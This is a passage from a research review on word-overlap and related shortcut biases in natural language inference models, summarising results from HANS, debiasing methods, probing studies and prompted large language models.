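| above 0, below 0.2 | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| none | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

With full overlap, BERT almost always predicts "entailment", and the gap between the two labels is 86 points. The gap shrinks to 10 points when overlap is between 0.8 and 1.0. Below 0.6 it reverses, reaching 41 points in the group just above zero. This reverse word-overlap bias covers a much wider range of overlap than the bias toward entailment.

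The sudden change at the top probably occurs because the hypothesis no longer contains a new word. An average SNLI hypothesis has about eight words, so an overlap between 0.8 and 1.0 usually means one word is new. That word often decides the label, as when "women" replaces "men" in the wheelchair example, and a model can detect it without analyzing the grammar. When no word is new, a model has to use word order and sentence structure.

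Every pair in HANS is in the first row of the table, so HANS doesn't test the other six groups. Full overlap is also rare, even in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found it in about 3% of pairs. Joshi and colleagues found the same contrast with BERT, which correctly classified 82.5% of the MNLI non-entailments with overlap above 0.8, compared with 12.9% of the non-entailments in HANS.

The 13.3% is probably too low, because some of the labels must be wrong. Gururangan and colleagues' percentages imply that SNLI has about 17,000 entailments with full overlap but only about 760 non-entailments. If annotators mislabeled 2% of those entailments as non-entailments, the mistakes would make up more than 40% of the non-entailment group, and BERT would lose points for correct answers. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI is noisy, especially in such rare groups. But the bias is real, since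 the same BERT models got only 29.3% of the non-entailments right in HANS, where templates determine the labels.

### Is the low-overlap pattern a shortcut or a lack of knowledge?

Entailments with few shared words are harder, so low accuracy on them doesn't have to come from a shortcut. Joshi and colleagues give the example of "He lives in the northern part of Canada", which implies "He stays in a cold place" only for a reader who knows about Canada's climate. If a model hasn't learned this, "neutral" is a reasonable answer.

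Two details in Rajaee and colleagues' results suggest that missing knowledge explains part of the pattern. RoBERTa, the stronger model, is 13 to 16 points more accurate than BERT on entailments in the two lowest-overlap groups, but only 4 points more accurate on full-overlap non-entailments. BERT also does better on entailments with no shared words than on those with a few, which would not happen if it simply counted shared words. Some hypotheses with no overlap may be easy because they are short and general, like "People are outside".

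The word-overlap stress test is better evidence of a shortcut. The phrase it adds requires no new knowledge, yet BERT misclassified over 90% of the entailments. The odd wording may also have contributed to these errors.

Other tests have been less direct. *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks* (2023) compares accuracy on the 1,000 lowest-overlap and 1,000 highest-overlap entailments in a validation set. Its baseline model got 86.2% of the low-overlap group right and 95.1% of the high-overlap group. The gap is much smaller than in the seven-group test, perhaps because groups of 1,000 also include pairs with moderate overlap.

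In *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, Rajaee and Monz (2024) removed most shared words by giving models a premise in one language and a hypothesis in another. They trained three multilingual models on English MNLI and tested them on XNLI, a set of NLI pairs that professional translators put into 14 other languages.

| Model | Both sentences in one language | Two languages |
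|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 65.7% | 54.5% |
| XLM-R | 74.2% | 64.8% |
| InfoXLM | 75.4% | 70.3% |

All three models lost accuracy, as expected if they had reverse bias. However, InfoXLM lost only about half as much as the others, although its inputs had equally few shared words. Its pretraining included translated text, so at least part of the other models' loss seems to come from difficulty connecting the two languages. Accuracy by label would help separate the causes, because reverse bias should mainly affect entailments.

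*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), which tests large language models on sentence pairs involving metaphors, also finds that accuracy tends to be lower when overlap is lower. But it measures overlap by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. That number also tends to rise with sentence length, and accuracy was lower on longer sentences too.

### What debiasing changes

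Rajaee and colleagues repeated the seven-group test with three debiasing methods: training for 20 passes over MNLI instead of three, a second round of training on forgettable examples, and a product of experts with TinyBERT as the biased model. All three raised accuracy on non-entailments with full overlap, the product of experts most. Accuracy on entailments fell, especially for BERT. At low overlap, the debiased models performed about as well as the ordinary ones or slightly worse.

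Longer training changed overall accuracy on HANS only slightly. BERT's rose from 63.9% to 65.8%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs, and RoBERTa's fell from 73.3% to 73.0%.

With the product of experts, BERT gained 33 points on HANS non-entailments but lost 27 on entailments, so the method mostly replaced one type of error with another.

F1 scores can easily obscure this trade-off. He et al. report that fitting the residuals of a biased model improved F1 on HANS non-entailments with little loss on entailments. But F1 for entailment also rises when a model accepts fewer invalid hypotheses. In Rajaee et al.'s results for the product of experts, BERT's accuracy on entailments fell by 27 points, while its F1 for entailment fell by only about 5, from 73 to 68.

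The product of experts also raised BERT's accuracy on WANLI, a dataset of examples that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers checked, from 56.9% to 71.6%. The other two methods raised it by about two points at most. The larger gain may come from better inference or from answering "non-entailment" more often. Rajaee and colleagues don't give separate WANLI results for each label, which would help distinguish these explanations.

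In principle, the product of experts should also help when overlap is low. If TinyBERT wrongly predicts non-entailment because the sentences share few words, the main model gets a larger gradient on that example. This may not help if the main model hasn't learned the fact or synonym that connects the sentences, because upweighting the example doesn't supply that information.

Zhou and Bansal's bag-of-words method improved accuracy on both high-overlap non-entailments and low-overlap entailments. But their low-overlap test added the phrase "and true is true", so a model could pass it without knowing more about words. The result might have been different for natural entailments with few shared words.

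### Why does training on forgettable examples work?

The usual explanation is that the forgettable examples include many exceptions to the shortcut, and the model learns from these. Rajaee and colleagues tested this by removing exceptions from the roughly 66,000 forgettable examples before the second round of training. The table shows accuracy on HANS, averaged over three runs.

| Removed before the second round | Pairs removed | BERT, all | BERT, non-entailment | RoBERTa, all | RoBERTa, non-entailment |
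|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no second round) | – | 63.9% | 29.3% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| nothing | 0 | 73.8% | 55.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |
| non-entailments with full overlap | 782 | 71.7% | 50.3% | 79.1% | 66.1% |
| non-entailments with overlap of 0.8 or more | 6,350 | 72.3% | 51.1% | 78.4% | 60.8% |
| entailments with overlap up to 0.2 | 1,801 | 73.7% | 55.4% | 79.3% | 68.7% |
| entailments with no overlap | 482 | 73.8% | 55.5% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

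Without the 782 pairs that most resemble the hard half of HANS, BERT kept about four fifths of its overall gain and RoBERTa kept all of it. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that these pairs are not the main reason the method works.

However, the exceptions seem to matter somewhat. The second round raised RoBERTa's accuracy on non-entailments by 21.5 points with all the examples, but by only 12.6 points without the 6,350 high-overlap ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed because accuracy on entailments rose from 88.1% to 95.9%.

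The models had already seen the removed pairs in the first round, when they trained on all of MNLI. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve without seeing these exceptions again, but not whether it could improve without ever seeing them. This may be why the result differs from earlier work by Tu and colleagues (2020), who, according to Rajaee and colleagues, found that removing such minority examples from the training set can substantially lower accuracy on sets like HANS.

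The remaining examples could still weaken the shortcut. In the full forgettable set, entailments have less overlap than other pairs, and removing 1% of the set barely changes that. A model trained further on the remaining examples could learn to give high overlap less weight without learning anything about word order. This would fit the earlier finding that some of the gain comes from lower entailment probabilities.

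The last two rows of the table are weak evidence about reverse bias. HANS contains no low-overlap entailments, so removing such examples from the training data would probably not affect the score.

### Overlap is easier to detect in debiased models

A model's accuracy doesn't show what information its vectors contain. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov examined the vectors directly with a probe, a small classifier trained on the vectors of a finished model. They froze BERT, took its vector for each sentence pair, and trained a linear probe to predict whether every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs had full overlap and half did not, so guessing would score 50%.

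A probe with enough training data can reach high accuracy even if the information is hard to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how quickly the probe learns:

1. Train the probe on the first 2% of the examples.
2. Have it predict the labels of the next few, and add up −log₂ of the probability it gives to each correct label. This is the number of bits needed to record those labels with the probe's help.
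3. Add those examples to the probe's training data, and repeat until it has covered the whole set.

The final measure is

compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with it

Without the probe, each yes/no label takes one bit to encode. A compression of 3.2 means the probe reduces this to about 0.31 bits, and a compression of 4.9 means about 0.20 bits. The table shows some results on MNLI. Its last column gives accuracy on HANS non-entailments that test the plain overlap rule.

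| BERT's training | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (random weights) | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| pretraining only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| ordinary NLI training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| product of experts, TinyBERT | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

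Ordinary NLI training makes overlap easier to detect in a model's vectors, and every debiasing method tested on MNLI makes it easier still. Strengthening the debiasing by increasing γ in the debiased focal loss steadily raised compression. Debiasing had no comparable effect on grammatical information such as tense or the number of the subject, so it doesn't make everything in the vectors easier to detect.

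The pattern has exceptions. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of focal loss lowered compression but still improved accuracy on HANS. Across methods, Mendelson and Belinkov report positive correlations between compression and robustness in six of seven comparisons, the exception being negation in MNLI. Each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is individually significant at the 5% level. The results are therefore better evidence that debiasing usually fails to remove overlap information than that more successful debiasing makes this information more accessible.

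Mendelson and Belinkov note that more accessible information isn't necessarily bad. A probe shows only what someone could extract from the vectors, and the model's own classifier may use that information well, badly or not at all.

### Necessary features and irrelevant ones

Joshi and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of feature that correlate with a label. An *irrelevant* feature, such as two exclamation marks at the end of a hypothesis, has no effect on the label. A *necessary* feature affects the label but doesn't determine it by itself. For example, removing "not" from a contradiction will often change the label, but adding "not" to another pair needn't produce a contradiction.

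They define this with two probabilities. For a feature x and a label y:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example with x and label y would no longer have label y if x were replaced.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an example without x and with a different label would get label y if x were added.

A feature is spurious if its probability of sufficiency is below one. By this definition, exclamation marks and "not" are both spurious, but only exclamation marks are irrelevant. To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace words in 20 examples and then labeled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation.

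The probability of necessity for word overlap depends heavily on how one replaces the words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and changing "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis lowers overlap and breaks the entailment. Changing "the actor" to "an actor" also lowers overlap but leaves the label unchanged, because entailment requires a match in meaning and shared words are just the easiest sign of one. Joshi and colleagues replace words with others that fit the sentence, and these are seldom synonyms. If they used only paraphrases, the probability of necessity would be close to zero.

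The distinction predicts how models behave. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI pairs with high overlap (above 0.8), in which each label was equally common, and tested it on pairs with low overlap (below 0.2). The model did poorly, especially on entailments, although overlap had given no clue to the label in training. When they split the data by punctuation instead, a model trained on one group did about equally well on the other. A model can learn to ignore an irrelevant feature from balanced data, but it needs knowledge for low-overlap entailments that it doesn't learn from high-overlap ones.

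They also erased each feature from RoBERTa's vectors with INLP, which removes one direction at a time. Erasing punctuation hardly affected accuracy. Overlap became hard to detect only after about 300 rounds, and accuracy on high-overlap non-entailments dropped sharply at about the same point. The result agrees with Ravuru and Srivastava's later results with LEACE.

### Can a model represent overlap without misusing it?

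A model can encode word overlap without relying on it alone, and a good model may have to. To determine that "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", a model has to detect both the matching words and the reversed roles. Joshi and colleagues call such a combination a composite feature, and a probe can detect overlap as one of its parts.

They demonstrated this with sequences of symbols. In one task, the label is 1 if either the first two symbols are identical or the symbol 2 occurs anywhere, but not both. A model can't solve this task without detecting the 2, even if the 2 is equally common with both labels. As expected, the 2 stayed easy to detect in the trained networks no matter how weakly it was correlated with the label. In a second task, where the 2 was irrelevant, it became harder to detect as the correlation weakened.

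A model with high compression may therefore use overlap correctly or treat it as evidence against entailment. The model that Sanh and colleagues trained with a very strong biased model did the latter, so it must have represented overlap well. We can tell the two cases apart only from a model's answers. If it uses overlap correctly, its accuracy on non-entailments with full overlap should rise without a similar drop on entailments, and Rajaee and colleagues' debiased BERT fails that test.

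Debiasing a model against a different cue can even increase its reliance on word overlap. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) built six artificial datasets with two planted cues. The first cue was a particular word or number, and the second was a match between the two inputs. The researchers debiased BERT against only the first cue. In the table, 0.5 means that BERT's answers don't depend on the matching cue, and 1.0 means that they always follow it.

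| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| synonyms and antonyms | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| logical "and" and "or" | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| pronouns that need common sense | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reweighting and product of experts nearly eliminated BERT's reliance on the first cue but made it rely more on the second. Accuracy on examples without either cue hardly improved, and on the pronoun task it stayed near 50%. The planted cues are simpler than those in MNLI, so the effect may be weaker on real data. Still, researchers have reason to check for overlap bias even when they debias against another cue, such as negation.

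It is also difficult to debias a model for low and high overlap at the same time. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) sets separate balancing targets for low, medium and high overlap, with boundaries at 0.4 and 0.6. This also addresses the reverse bias, but the high-overlap group still mixes pairs with full overlap and pairs where a new word reveals the label.

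Lowering overlap throughout the training data can also cause new errors. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) translated MNLI's training sentences into Finnish and back into English. Because premises and hypotheses were translated separately, a word they shared could come back as two different words. RoBERTa trained on these pairs scored 80.6% on the word-overlap stress test, up from 64.9%, and lost less than a point on ordinary English examples. But its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on the antonym test, where two nearly identical sentences contradict each other because of one word. The model had probably learned to overlook differences in wording, including some that change the meaning.

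## Do large language models still take the shortcut?

Large language models still take shortcuts in the published tests, though not always the ones BERT took. In 2024, prompted GPT-4 rejected every invalid hypothesis that only rearranged the premise's words, but it accepted about a quarter of those copied from an unbroken stretch of the premise. Fine-tuning on MNLI can bring word-overlap bias back, even in models with dozens of times as many parameters as BERT. Large models also tend to accept a hypothesis because it is familiar from pretraining. Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2023 and 2025, so it doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

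### What stronger pretraining changed

Better pretraining had already reduced word-overlap bias before researchers began prompting models. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues trained several networks on MNLI for *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020). A BERT network with no pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, about chance, while pretrained BERT-base scored 62.5%. RoBERTa-base, which has the same design but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1%.

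Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, then compared models of different sizes.

| Model | Parameters | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4 million | 67.4% | 50.0% |
| BERT-mini | 11 million | 76.3% | 52.3% |
| BERT-medium | 42 million | 80.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 84.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.0% | 82.1% |
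| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 84.2% | 69.2% |

The small BERT models improved on MNLI as they grew but stayed near chance on HANS. ALBERT-base, which reuses the same weights in every layer, matched BERT-base with a tenth of the parameters, so parameter count isn't the whole explanation. The training software also mattered. BERT-base scored 69% on HANS with the researchers' own training code and 54% with code from a standard library, a larger difference than most debiasing methods produce.

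Tu and colleagues think pretrained models do better because they learn more from the few exceptions in MNLI, not because they can infer a rule they have never seen. They found 727 non-entailments with full overlap in the training data. To test their explanation, they ranked all the non-entailments by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS, while removing as many random examples did no harm. The 6.4% amounts to well over 10,000 examples, so the models probably learn from pairs with partial overlap as well as from the 727.

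The exceptions also take longer to learn. MNLI accuracy leveled off after about three passes over the data, but HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Longer training doesn't always help much, though. Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 passes and gained only two points on HANS.

Pretraining helped much less on PAWS, a set of paraphrase questions with swapped words. In one pair, the first question asks what is "classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich", and the second asks the reverse. BERT-base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, no better than BERT without pretraining (40.6%). PAWS sentences are about twice as long as those in HANS, and Tu and colleagues suspect that models need many more exceptions to learn such patterns. A model that scores well on HANS may therefore still do poorly on longer, natural sentences.

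Bhargava and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was adapters, which leave the pretrained weights unchanged and train small added layers. This should protect any knowledge that fine-tuning would destroy, but RoBERTa-base with adapters scored 57% on HANS, compared with 73% after ordinary fine-tuning in the same software. The second was a BERT version of Zhou and Bansal's HEX projection, which scored 51% on HANS. That model got 56% on MNLI, less than a bag-of-words model, so its training had probably failed and the result is weak evidence about the projection. They ran each experiment once.

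### Prompted models in 2024

A prompted model gets the task as an instruction, sometimes with a few solved examples, and its weights don't change. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested such models in October 2024 with a collection called Shortcut Suite. It contains ordinary MNLI pairs, pairs from the three HANS groups, and MNLI pairs with a phrase such as "and green is not red" added to the hypothesis.

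The HANS columns below give accuracy on non-entailments, then on entailments. "Three examples" means the prompt included three solved MNLI pairs, and "step by step" means it included no examples but told the model to reason before answering.

| Model and prompt | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Negation phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 100 / 96.7 | 73.5 / 95.8 | 80.0 / 96.7 | 54.3% |
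| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3% | 100 / 94.0 | 61.3 / 98.0 | 94.0 / 96.0 | 58.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 97.7 / 81.3 | 48.6 / 88.6 | 47.2 / 77.9 | 53.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 83.8 / 69.5 | 58.3 / 58.6 | 40.2 / 67.5 | 39.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three examples | 61.7% | 38.7 / 93.3 | 23.3 / 91.3 | 9.3 / 96.7 | 50.0% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 57.7% | 40.7 / 66.9 | 53.8 / 61.6 | 34.9 / 77.8 | 52.4% |
| LLaMA2-70B, three examples | 57.8% | 3.6 / 100 | 3.1 / 99.8 | 1.6 / 99.6 | 45.2% |
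| LLaMA3-70B | 74.5% | 96.8 / 94.3 | 39.9 / 99.7 | 11.1 / 83.9 | 59.7% |
| LLaMA3-70B, step by step | 79.0% | 99.1 / 79.2 | 58.2 / 93.9 | 71.6 / 48.5 | 62.1% |

Without examples, GPT-4 averaged about 90% across its six HANS scores. McCoy and colleagues' crowd workers scored 76%, and their linguists scored 97%. GPT-4 wrongly answered "entailment" more often than it wrongly rejected it, so it still had some bias, but far less than BERT.

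Some models did much worse when given three solved examples. LLaMA2-70B labelled nearly every HANS hypothesis as entailed, including 96.4% of the non-entailed ones in the overlap group. The examples may have made "entailment" a more likely answer. They came from MNLI, where high overlap usually does mean entailment, but a model could hardly learn that pattern from three pairs.

When Yuan and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5-Turbo examples from the test's own group, its accuracy in the overlap group, averaged over the two labels, was 88%, compared with 66% with MNLI examples and 77% with none. This average was higher than with no examples in all three groups, so their conclusion that even these examples are worse than none holds only for the non-entailments in two of the groups.

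In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had only been through pretraining. The models did poorly on HANS and MNLI when given no examples. One example from the same benchmark helped considerably, and accuracy stopped improving at about ten examples.

The negation result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 lost 31 points and predicted contradiction more often, as expected from contradiction-word bias. However, one of the six added phrases, "and history never change", is not a logical truth, so a careful reader could say that the premise doesn't support it. GPT-4 also fell to 67.4% when the added phrases contained no negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, so much of the loss may come from the odd wording.

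Errors on ordinary MNLI pairs needn't involve a shortcut. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the wrong answers given by Llama 3.1 405B, the best model they tested, and found the label debatable in every case.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on constituent non-entailments from 80% to 94% but lowered it on subsequence non-entailments from 73.5% to 61.3%. Each group has only five non-entailment templates, so a change on one construction could explain either result. GPT-4's step-by-step scores on HANS are also all multiples of 1/150, which suggests each is based on only 150 pairs.

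Some of the largest accuracy gains don't reflect better understanding. Yuan and colleagues point out that step-by-step reasoning raised LLaMA2-13B's accuracy on constituent non-entailments by 40.9 points but lowered its accuracy on the entailments by 42 points, so the average stayed at about 48%. LLaMA3-70B's average on the same group rose from 47% to 60%, though it rejected half of the valid hypotheses.

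The written reasoning shows where some answers go wrong. Yuan and colleagues describe three kinds of error but don't count how often each occurs:

- **Distraction.** A premise repeats "red is red" and ends "Look, there's a legend here". The model treats it as nothing but repetition and answers "neutral" to a hypothesis about a well-known hero.
- **Disguised comprehension.** The premise is "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers". The model restates it as some doctors believing *that* the managers introduced the bankers, and concludes that the managers did so.
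- **Logical fallacy.** From "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", the model infers that the judge knew the lawyer.

In the last two examples, the model argues for the answer that the shortcut would give. Its explanations may not reveal what caused those answers, but they show that explaining an answer does not guarantee that the model avoids the shortcut.

Word overlap can also misdirect a model's reasoning. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024), in *First Heuristic Then Rational*, gave models arithmetic problems with an irrelevant statement added. If the question was how many apples Judy has, the statement might be about Judy's mother. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 used the irrelevant statement in 35.5% of its solutions when the statement shared a name with the question and in 21.1% when it didn't. For PaLM2, the figures were 57.9% and 18.4%. In a second experiment with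 longer artificial problems, both models chose misleading statements more often in the early steps, when more steps remained before the answer. The result may not carry over to NLI, because these problems need several reasoning steps and HANS pairs usually need few.

### Fine-tuning can bring the shortcut back

Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, used HANS to test whether a fine-tuned model and a prompted model would do better if the input included a meaning graph, which records who did what to whom. An automatic parser produced the graphs in a format called Abstract Meaning Representation.

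| Input | Fine-tuned BERT-base: MNLI | HANS | Prompted GPT-4o: MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentences only | 84% | 52% | 91% | 82% |
| sentences and graphs as text | 83% | 47% | 75% | 87% |
| graphs only | 74% | 51% | 68% | 70% |

GPT-4o, given only the sentences, scored 30 points higher than BERT on HANS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because GPT-4o is also a much larger and newer model.

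The graphs raised GPT-4o's score on HANS but lowered its score on MNLI by 16 points. Min, Yang and Wein found that small differences in wording produced different graphs, which made the model more likely to answer "non-entailment". That answer is correct for half of HANS, so GPT-4o's score there could rise even if the model got no better at interpreting meaning.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence about fine-tuning in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (September 2026). They trained LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI.

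| Model and training | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, ordinary | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, contrastive | 91.5% | 98.7% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ordinary | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive | 92.9% | 99.0% | 50.3% |

With ordinary training, both models beat RoBERTa-large on MNLI but did worse on HANS, where they still accepted more than half of the invalid hypotheses. BERT-base remains more biased than either. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinarily trained BERT-base got 9.5% of the lexical-overlap non-entailments right.

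Shortcut Suite tested a similar model, LLaMA3-8B, by prompting it without examples, which allows a rough comparison of before and after fine-tuning. LLaMA3-8B scored 62% on MNLI and averaged 84% on HANS entailments and 59% on non-entailments. The fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 scored 30 points higher on MNLI, but its overall HANS accuracy was about the same, and almost all its errors were false entailments. The models and prompts differ, so this isn't a controlled test, but Utama and colleagues saw the same kind of change when they fine-tuned RoBERTa.

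The contrastive method in the table adds a written description of the task to training. Each example appears three times: alone, with a statement of the right principle, and with a statement of a misleading one. The loss is

L = L₀ + λ (L₊ − γ L₋)

where the three terms are the losses for those versions. Training therefore makes the correct label more likely under the right principle and, with a small weight γ, less likely under the misleading one. Gao and colleagues gained 8 and 5 points on the non-entailments and lost about one point at most on the entailments, a much better exchange than the product of experts gave BERT. But the method requires someone to describe the shortcut, and most of the bias remained.

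### Accepting what is familiar

Large models also have a shortcut that they didn't learn from NLI training data. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) found that models tend to predict entailment when they would label the hypothesis true even without the premise. They tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on short sentence pairs in which the inference works in only one direction. For example, "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", but owning a company doesn't imply having bought it.

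"Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks" (McKenna et al., 2023) first asked LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM whether each hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. It then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the premise almost never supported the hypothesis. The models were about twice as likely to predict entailment if they had called the hypothesis true (1.9 times for LLaMA, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM). Word overlap can't easily explain this, because the names in the two sentences matched in every pair.

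McKenna and colleagues also compared pairs where familiarity points to the correct label with pairs where it points to the wrong one. The table uses a score that is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation of the labels.

| Model | Familiarity right | Familiarity wrong | Names removed: right | Names removed: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
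| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Replacing names with labels such as "location X" narrowed the gap for every model, which suggests that names help a model recall its training text. Prompting the models to ignore memorized information changed little. LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so instruction tuning can't be the source of the effect.

Familiarity is sometimes a reasonable basis for accepting a hypothesis, because the usual definition of NLI allows background knowledge and a well-known fact is still likely to be true when the premise is irrelevant. It is a bad basis when the task is to check a claim against a particular document, since a model could mark a claim as supported because it is true, even if the document never mentions it.

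Word frequency is a related cue. Specific verbs entail more general ones, as "whisper" entails "talk", and the general verbs are usually more common. A model can therefore often guess the direction of an inference from word frequency alone. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested what happens to this cue when models train on valid but counterfactual inferences.

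| Model | Before: frequency right | Before: frequency wrong | After: frequency right | After: frequency wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement was on pairs where the cue gives the right answer, so the models seem to have learned the frequency pattern rather than the inference, much as BERT learned word overlap from MNLI. The DeepSeek model, which was trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, also used the cue.

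*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) described such errors mathematically, as a conflict between the evidence in a prompt and the frequency of competing associations in pretraining. *Caliper* (2026) replaced familiar nouns in two sets of causal questions, and the average accuracy of nine leading models fell by 29.6 points on one set and 18.0 on the other. Strong models evidently still depend on familiar words, but some of this loss is reasonable, because judging what things cause often requires knowing what they are.

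### Word overlap in models that grade summaries

Language models also grade text, and their preferences can vary with word overlap. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models with about 1 to 12 billion parameters to choose between a human summary and a machine-written one. All but the smallest model chose the machine-written summary more often when the two summaries shared fewer words and short phrases.

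The measure compares the two candidates with each other, not with the source article, so this isn't the word-overlap bias of NLI models. When the candidates shared most of their words, a grader had little reason to prefer either, and its choice tended to depend on which came first. Fang and colleagues also had no human ratings of the summaries, so some of the machine summaries may have been better.

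### Newer models and leaked test sets

Researchers seem to have published few HANS scores for the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% accuracy for a very small model, a prompted Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. Amplifying the parts of the network that link a noun to a later verb, as in "the senator that the actor saw", raised accuracy to 54.9%. Without separate scores for the two labels, it isn't clear whether the model used grammar better or just changed how often it answered "entailment".

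HANS has been public since 2019, so a newer model could also score well on it by memorizing its sentences and labels during training. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) warn in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that such leakage inflates scores and that its extent is unknown because it is hard to measure.

Madaan and colleagues could measure test-set contamination because they trained two Llama-3-style models themselves, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They searched the pretraining data for eight-token sequences from each test example, then compared accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the examples that had few or no matches. They found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data and no inflated scores.

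This is reassuring about pretraining on ordinary web text, but it doesn't rule out leakage in other models. The 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on HANS, so leakage could hardly have inflated its score. An exact search would also miss new sentences built from the same templates. Companies may add NLI data later in training, which the search didn't cover.

GPT-4's uneven scores in Shortcut Suite are some evidence that it did not memorize HANS wholesale. The three HANS groups come from the same public dataset, so a model that had memorized it should do well on all of them. GPT-4 correctly labeled 100% of the overlap non-entailments but only 73.5% of the subsequence ones. It could still have learned some of the constructions from published examples, since papers on NLI have quoted sentences about actors, judges and lawyers for years.
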